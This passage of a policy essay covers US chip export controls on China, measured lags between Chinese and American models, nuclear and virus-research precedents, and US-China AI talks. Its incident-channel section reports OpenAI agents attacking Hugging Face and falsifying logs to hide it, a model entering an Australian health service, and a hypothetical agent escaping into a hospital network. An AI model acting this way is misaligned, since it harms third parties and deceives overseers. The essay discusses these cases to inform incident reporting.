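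By then the locks were much more complicated. Some allowed only a few wrong codes before disabling the weapon, and designers placed parts of the system deep inside the warhead, so explaining the lock meant explaining part of the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a 2024 study by Ding, which concludes from such cases that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

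The refusals did not stop China from having nuclear weapons. They may have left those weapons less secure, but too little is public about how China controls its warheads to tell.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists grew out of ordinary physics exchanges in the late 1970s, and the United States gained a lot from them. At Lop Nur, Agnew collected rock samples from the drilling for Los Alamos to analyse. Three members of a five-person group that visited the site in 1990 were associated with American foreign intelligence analysis. Pan, who has written a history of US-China nuclear diplomacy, says that information about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. The Department of Energy refused when Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994.

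The Americans also had a safety motive. Hecker went to China in March 1994, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, because he was worried about how well China guarded its nuclear materials. At a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He says he has seen them improve dramatically since then, over some 40 visits.

That July, the State Department asked for a formal programme of exchanges with Chinese scientists. Prindle (1998) describes the rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The exchanges initially covered arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A group from six American agencies oversaw the work, both sides had to contribute, and no money went to China.

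The main project was a joint demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material, planned for July 1998 in a vault-like room near Beijing. China would provide the room, the material and the measuring equipment, and the American laboratories would provide sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Earlier, 18 Chinese weapons scientists had traveled 28 hours to a workshop on export controls to hear how American laboratories help their government decide which technologies to restrict.

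China also limited what it shared. One of its institutes declined to join a study of tremors from mining because the data might help outsiders work out the power of past Chinese nuclear tests.

Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories, so she had reason to describe them favourably. A year later, on 25 May 1999, a congressional panel chaired by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of acquiring classified information on seven types of American thermonuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*. The Cox Report said that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside the official sessions, which helped China choose whom to target for secrets.

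The allegations led to the programme's suspension. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the beginning and taken steps to control it, which the Cox Report did not discuss. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, another participating laboratory, also thought the programme had only just begun to produce benefits. His account shows only that the programme had rules, and visitors could still have learned sensitive information in informal conversation.

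The espionage evidence is also hard to interpret. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the FBI's case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, collapsed and that he left jail in 2000. But American intelligence agencies had concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying. They also listed contacts with scientists, conferences, publications and China's own research as sources of its progress, and said they could not determine how much each had contributed.

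Ending the exchanges cut the Americans off from the people who looked after China's weapons material. The US embassy had called the export control workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment. Chinese weapons development continued, and Hecker says China is moving towards near parity with Russia and the United States.

Civilian cooperation lasted longer. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, experts from both countries met there for unofficial talks in July 2026.

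Pan describes how the United States restricted nuclear power technology after years of sharing it with China. China bought the design of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in a deal that the US government endorsed in 2006. American prosecutors say Chinese hackers were stealing more from the company while the two sides negotiated the legal transfer. In 2018 the US government heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. The restrictions ended a planned reactor project with Bill Gates's company TerraPower. China has kept building reactors, and Pan expects it to have more nuclear power capacity than the United States by 2030.

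Pan and Hecker both favour cooperation and are writing a longer history together, so they are not independent witnesses. But Pan also reports an outcome that complicates the case for cooperation. In the 1990s, American experts helped China set up export controls to keep China from spreading nuclear technology. China now uses the same system to threaten to cut off supplies of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. A country can use even a rule-making technique, which has no military power of its own, against the country that taught it.

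### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011, research teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research say it can show which natural viruses to watch. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape, or that someone could follow the published method to make one.

On 17 October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for some of this research. The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped 21 projects and later exempted about half of them. Officials lifted the pause in December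 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. By 2019 they had approved new bird flu experiments by both the Wisconsin and Rotterdam teams.

The pause delayed those teams by several years. It also affected research outside the United States, because Americans were funding the work in Rotterdam.

In the spring of 2014, several months before the pause, NIH awarded a grant for research on bat coronaviruses to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. EcoHealth passed roughly $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over about five years. This grant is the main example behind the common claim that the pause pushed dangerous research into China, but the grant came first, so the pause can't have caused the partnership. The pause also applied to American funding abroad, so moving an experiment to Wuhan would not have exempted it.

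The dispute is about whether the pause should have stopped some of the Wuhan experiments. Researchers there gave a bat virus called WIV1 the spike proteins of other bat viruses, which those viruses use to enter cells. When NIH raised the question in 2016, EcoHealth argued that WIV1 was not known to infect people and differed substantially from SARS. NIH accepted that the pause did not apply, but told EcoHealth to stop and report back if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

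In 2021 NIH disclosed that mice infected with one of the hybrids had become sicker than mice infected with WIV1. It said EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH maintained that the experiment fell outside its definition of restricted research. Critics such as Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said it was the kind of work the pause was meant to stop. In 2024 a senior NIH official, Lawrence Tabak, told a congressional panel that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the sense the rules covered.

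The rule depended on what researchers expected before an experiment, and the people who knew most about the likely result also wanted the funding. A ban on sharing AI safety research that is "reasonably expected" to advance capabilities would have the same weakness.

China was also doing research of this kind before the American pause. In 2013, a team in Harbin reported making hybrids of bird flu and human flu that spread through the air between guinea pigs. An American restriction could not stop a Chinese laboratory with Chinese funding, but that does not mean it moved American work to China. To show that the pause moved research, someone would have to trace the halted projects and find that their plans or researchers had moved abroad, and the Wuhan grant does not provide that evidence.

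None of this settles how COVID-19 began. NIH said the viruses in the experiments it funded were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it, but that does not rule out other work at the institute as the source. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether the pandemic started with an infected animal or a laboratory accident, and most of those that favour one explanation have low confidence in it.

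In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The order also paused such funding at home until officials wrote a new policy. The foreign funding ban keeps American money and expertise out of risky experiments abroad, which helps if the laboratories are careless. But it can't stop experiments that China pays for, and it gives up the funder's right to ask what happened. That right was weaker than it looked, because NIH did not get the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks when it asked for them.

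### Where the comparison with AI fails

Someone with a perfect design for an atomic bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are scarce, and making them takes large plants that other countries can often detect. An AI model has no such bottleneck once it exists, because a thief can copy its weights. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but running a stolen model takes far fewer of them than training a new one.

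Spying saved the Soviets one or two years in building a bomb, but that is a poor guide to what an AI lab could lose. Fuchs gave Moscow instructions, and Soviet engineers spent years carrying them out. Stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb, so the case for guarding them is stronger than the nuclear record suggests. A stolen training method is more like what Fuchs provided, but a well-equipped lab might put it to use in weeks.

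Verification is also harder to carry over to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspections and exchanges of missile data. They suggest that the United States and China could compare ways of testing whether AI models would help someone make biological weapons. But a detailed test of this kind might help a rival make a weapon, whereas telling it how many missiles you have doesn't help it build one. The precedent therefore supports checking each other's claims better than it supports sharing tests, and even checking would be harder with AI because copies of a file are much harder to count than missiles.

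The nuclear restrictions also worked through governments that controlled nearly all the important research. In 1946 Congress could close off American bomb work with one law, and in the 1990s six agencies could review what the weapons laboratories discussed with China. Most frontier AI work, however, belongs to companies. They have customers and staff from many countries, and their commercial reasons for secrecy don't always match their government's security reasons.

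In some ways, virus research resembles AI research more than nuclear research does. Viruses multiply, genetic sequences can be sent as computer files, and scientists in many countries publish their methods, although growing and testing a virus takes hands-on laboratory skill. But the 2014 pause worked because the US government was funding the experiments. A similar pause in federal funding would barely slow OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for their own research.

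## Whether restrictions have stopped or moved AI development in China

American secrecy delayed the British and Soviet bombs but prevented neither. The nearest equivalents in AI are the controls on advanced chips that the United States has applied to China since 2022. Such controls can prevent China from ever getting a capability, delay it, or lead China to get it by another route, such as renting chips in Malaysia or making its own. Another route usually takes time, so a capability gained that way is often delayed too.

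It is hard to find a capability that the controls have prevented. Kimi K3 can already complete the simulated attack on a company network, though only rarely. The controls may have delayed Moonshot AI or made it look for computing power elsewhere, but a test score doesn't show how the company achieved this. When Chinese labs still lack something, such as a match for Mythos Preview, nobody can yet tell whether the controls have prevented it or only delayed it.

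### What the chip controls restrict

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and companies need many more to serve their customers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones. After the US government restricted exports of the most advanced chips in 2022, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within the limits.

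Washington later relaxed the controls. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, though Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is better still, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips bound for China in the United States, and the US government collected a 25% tariff.

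Few Nvidia H200 chips reached mainland China, mostly because of the Chinese government. It at first allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a total of more than 400,000, and Nvidia had orders by March 2026. By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the companies then held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips, which had to pass through American territory, might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

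H200 deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing approved the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*.

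Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That was about as much capacity as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

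On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against large-scale renting of computing power by Chinese-owned companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips running at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them. It also covers computing rented through an intermediary, and chips already in place if the data centre later serves a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

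Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. By a rough calculation, 750 chips would need more than seven months to do the same, assuming a plausible 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip. The limit therefore allows experiments and small models but makes renting a poor way to train a frontier model. Officials could still grant licences, since they will decide applications case by case.

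The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, included an export control on the weights of advanced models. The new rule removes that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American companies therefore keep their weights in the United States mainly by choice, although the government can still intervene, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

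### How far behind Chinese models are

The lag is the time by which one group's best models trail another's on the same measure. Published figures differ because they compare different models on different tests.

The most direct comparison of the two countries comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

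Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so this lag is not the gap between the countries, though people often quote it that way. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. A one-month difference between two such averages is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

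Government testers have published their own figures. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only the cyberattack skills of two Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers cyberattack and general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results from September and October.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Kind of test | Lag in months |
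|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | Broad index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Broad index | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Broad set | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Broad set | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Cyberattack | About 4 |
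| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 |

Open-weight models have been catching up at cyberattack on UK AISI's tests, which had shown a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months in October comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

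UK AISI's range of four to seven months comes mainly from two kinds of task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a plan over many steps, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it didn't adjust its setup to get their best performance.

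The measured gap between Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and the best American models varies a lot by test. CAISI found them about level on high-school mathematics competitions. On a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Companies can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably the better guide. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on the private test CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

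Headlines about China catching up have often relied on one kind of test. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in July, after Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at designing web pages. By November the best public American model had a clear lead on a combined index.

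Most published figures for the gap also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Using preliminary scores on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was at the level American models had reached about five months earlier. But on the trend for Chinese models, it would take until March 2027 for one to match Mythos Preview, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months.

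That forecast is rough, partly because scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from another index. But a government that wants to know how long China will take to match a new American capability needs the forward-looking number, which may be about twice the one reported in the news.

None of these figures covers models that labs use internally before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before outsiders did. Chinese labs may also hold models back, so the figures could be too high or too low.

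### Why the lag doesn't settle the argument

China's lag of a few months behind the United States doesn't show what the controls have done, because nobody has seen how Chinese labs would have developed without them. Supporters of the controls can point out that the lag exists, and critics can point out that it is short. There is also no good before-and-after comparison, since Epoch AI's figures for the two countries begin in 2023 and the controls began in 2022.

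Chinese labs can also make up for missing chips by copying American models' answers, renting computing power abroad, buying Chinese chips and finding methods that need less computing. A seven-month lag could mean that the controls delayed Chinese labs by a year and these workarounds recovered five months, or that the labs started seven months behind and the controls didn't delay them at all.

Better methods alone can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 3, which the American company xAI had introduced six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 100 times as much computing to train. Also in August, OpenAI, which has far more chips than DeepSeek, released an open-weight model that scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.1 and took almost as little computing. Efficient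 training therefore seems to have spread across the industry regardless of the controls, rather than arising at DeepSeek because chips were scarce.

The lag also doesn't measure how much AI each country can run. Two countries may have equally capable models while one can run ten times as many copies, so the controls could hold China back considerably without changing the lag. Quantity matters for some of the dangers that worry people most, such as attacks by hundreds of agents or the use of AI to speed up AI research. It also affects ordinary business, because a company short of chips can't serve as many customers.

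### Evidence that the controls hold China back

Chinese companies' behaviour is the best evidence that they are short of good chips. They ordered the H200 when it was already a generation old, and they rented American chips in other countries when they couldn't import them. Smuggling has also been reported, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), and the Commerce Department allegedly ignored it. Companies that could get equally good chips at home would have little reason to go to this trouble.

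Estimates of training compute also show a gap between American and Chinese models. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released almost six months later, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels both American estimates speculative, but they would have to be far too high for the gap to disappear.

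This evidence is much stronger for a shortage of chips than for a delay in development. Chinese companies would probably have trained larger models with more chips, but nobody knows whether those models would have arrived a month or a year sooner. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American, but this is only weak evidence that the export controls slowed Chinese labs, because American labs also have more money and started ahead.

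Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed for export, so their effect on the lag could not be tested. If hundreds of thousands of the chips had gone into Chinese data centres in early 2026 and the lag had then shrunk, that would have been decent evidence that the controls had been working. Beijing's decision also means that Washington is not solely responsible for the shortage of H200s in China.

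The November rule may be more informative. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If rented chips were important to Chinese labs and officials refuse most licences, the lag should grow later that year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, which would imply a great deal of renting. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips. Jefferies could be right about the lost Chinese demand and Kress about total revenue.

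### Evidence that they speed up substitution

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to gain from this argument, but the reasoning is sound. A new chipmaker struggles to win customers from an established one whose chips are better and whose software engineers already know. If a government removes the established supplier, customers have to make the local chips work, and the local chipmaker earns money to improve them.

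Lifting the export controls would probably not restore China's old dependence on Nvidia. Chinese-made chips were taking over the Chinese market by August 2026, according to James. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is stronger evidence. Washington had offered a much better chip than the H20, and China turned it down to protect its own industry. Some side effects of the controls may therefore be permanent.

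The case has gaps, though. Beijing was already subsidising domestic chips before 2022, so the controls may only have hastened a shift to them that was coming anyway. China's import limits also suggest that its chips are still worse, because a government doesn't usually need to discourage companies from buying inferior foreign ones. And Chinese chipmakers' large share of a market without their strongest competitor is weak evidence that their chips can train a frontier model.

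Software can also substitute for chips. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that determines how efficiently a chip runs. A lab with too few chips could use such a model to get more out of each one. But American labs can do the same with their own models, so this helps Chinese labs keep pace more than it helps them catch up.

The United States also keeps more control over some ways around the restrictions than others. When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, the work still depends on American chips, and American law can apply to it. The November rule is an attempt to use that power. The United States has little control over a model trained in China on Chinese chips. A rule that closes data centres abroad to Chinese companies may therefore widen the lag for a while, but also give those companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

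The controls may well be slowing Chinese labs now and weakening America's leverage over them later. The evidence for a current shortage of computing power is somewhat stronger than the evidence for a later loss of leverage, because the shortage shows up in what companies try to buy and how much computing they use. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends a good deal on when the most dangerous capabilities arrive. A delay now should matter more to someone who expects them within two years, while someone who expects them in 15 years should worry more about losing China's dependence on American chips, which might have lasted into the 2030s.

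These results don't apply directly to safety research, because officials can stop chips at a port, as they did with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, but can't stop a training method that way. If controls on chips, which are large and traceable, leave Chinese labs only months behind, keeping a short idea secret will probably delay them less.

### What four to seven months are worth

A few months sounds short, but AI models improve quickly. One common measure is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a person would need. scaling01 puts the doubling time of this measure at about four months. On that trend, the leader's tasks are longer than the follower's by a factor of

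2<sup>*L*/4</sup>

where *L* is the lag in months. A lag of four months gives a factor of 2, and a lag of seven months gives about 3.4. If the leader's best model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, a follower four months behind can do eight-hour tasks, and one seven months behind can do tasks of just under five hours.

These figures are only a rough illustration, because the doubling time comes from tests on software tasks, while the lags come from a broad index or from cyberattack tests. UK AISI's results suggest that the lag may be longer on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the broad figures would understate the difference. Progress also comes in jumps, and UK AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The factor also depends on the doubling time. If tasks doubled in length every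 six months instead of four, a seven-month lag would give a factor of about 2.2.

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In four months, the makers of widely used software could repair many flaws, as the Firefox developers did with Mythos Preview. A government could have its hospitals and power companies tested and tell them what to fix first. A lab could use the time for safety tests, if it were willing to slow down.

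An attacker can study a published security fix to learn where the flaw was. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers would therefore need to use some of their preparation time to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

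Other preparations take much longer than seven months. Hospitals can't replace all their old equipment in that time, and governments seldom write major rules so quickly. In January 2025, Patel described Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and the Biden administration published a rule that would have restricted it. The government never enforced that rule, and its replacement came 22 months later, a delay longer than the widest gap Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models. A government that starts preparing only after a dangerous capability appears could therefore easily use up the whole lead.

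## Arrangements that need little trust

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024, though neither government trusts the other. They have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, less formally, to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Researchers have looked for ways to check another country's claims without seeing its models. These measures expose less sensitive material than sharing weights or detailed tests would, but much of this work isn't usable yet.

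### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans concentrated on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Americans came away dissatisfied, the Chinese got no relief from the restrictions, and no second round followed. But in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

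The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the talks until spring 2026, when Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both countries. At a summit in Beijing that May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

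Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

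The two texts agree on the main points, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", so only the American wording allows an earlier meeting. The White House text also calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, which is Trump's preferred name for it, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

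The difference in names is probably harmless. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could claim that the American text doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

The two sides also wanted to discuss different things in November. Bessent expected to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping people in command. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, described a more procedural agenda in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would define a major risk, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. They would also decide what should happen if a government failed to report an incident, which goes further than anything Bessent has publicly proposed.

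Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a say. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated Beijing's support for a central United Nations role. Some Chinese analysts worry that an arrangement between only two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, according to Geopolitechs.

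It is unclear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, described it as upcoming. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. Officials may have met privately, postponed the session, or decided that the conversation in Shenzhen was enough. There is no public sign that the session produced a definition of an incident or an exchange of testing methods.

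### The unwritten military understanding

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could apply to any AI, including non-military systems such as chatbots.

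Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation, or would have to confirm each strike. These are very different requirements. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders without clear limits could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. American commanders would face the same pressure.

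Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding therefore exposes no secrets, but each side has to rely almost entirely on the other's word. It may still do some good inside each country, because an officer who opposes an autonomous weapon can now cite what the president said. I don't expect it to restrain either army if that army is losing a war.

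### How a warning would reach the other country

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and enters the computers of a hospital in Ohio. For the incident channel to help, the company must notice, tell its government and give officials enough detail to judge the event. The Chinese government must then decide that the event is serious enough and notify Washington, and the Americans must do something useful with the information.

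Developers can find it hard to notice when an agent misbehaves. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to conceal what they were doing. A developer may see nothing if the agent runs on an open-weight model that somebody else has downloaded. Under the Z.AI and Concordia AI framework, developers would release some riskier models in stages or keep them on their own computers while assessing them, which would let the developers keep seeing what users were doing, at least for a while.

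Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* concentrates on the next step, the report from company to government. China's government can demand such a report, but it divides oversight of AI among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified specialists work at private research institutes, which can't require a company to open its internal records. A report about the Ohio hospital might go to an office that couldn't judge it, or several offices might each wait for another to act.

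If the company were in San Francisco, no federal law would specifically require it to report the escape, and Congress has not passed the bills that would. Some states have their own rules, but California's generally give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is far too long when an agent is loose in a hospital network. The accord that American companies signed at the White House in September doesn't set a deadline or require them to tell a regulator.

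Lee and Hedlin note that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report AI incidents to the government, but it can't impose them. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for UK AISI, even though American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies released one. An American official who received a report might therefore have few people to ask about it.

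The two governments also have to agree on a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

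In one of the OpenAI incidents, in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, the intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

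A low threshold would produce more notices and reveal more of each country's failures, while a high one would leave small intrusions unreported, and those are the easiest to mistake for spying. I think a lower threshold is better for agents that enter systems in the other country, because the sender often can't tell how much harm they have done there. The threshold could be higher for an escape that stays within one country.

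VOA's experts suggest that a small technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes, send the notice. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons. No public text names the staff on either side or specifies what they should do after an alert.

A notice about the Ohio hospital would be most useful if it listed the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used and the signs that identify it. The hospital could check these against its own records and block the addresses without having to trust anything else in the notice.

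The Americans would find it much harder to establish that the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A state could attack on purpose and send an apologetic notice as cover. The Americans could check whether the intrusion stopped when the Chinese said it had, and whether the agent had looked for anything a spy would want. Passing both checks would be evidence of good faith, though a patient spy could also pass them.

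A rival also learns from a notice that a company has a capable agent and failed to contain it. If the agent used an unpatched flaw in widely used software, the sender could describe the flaw only to the software's maker and give the foreign government just the addresses and times. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its durability will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

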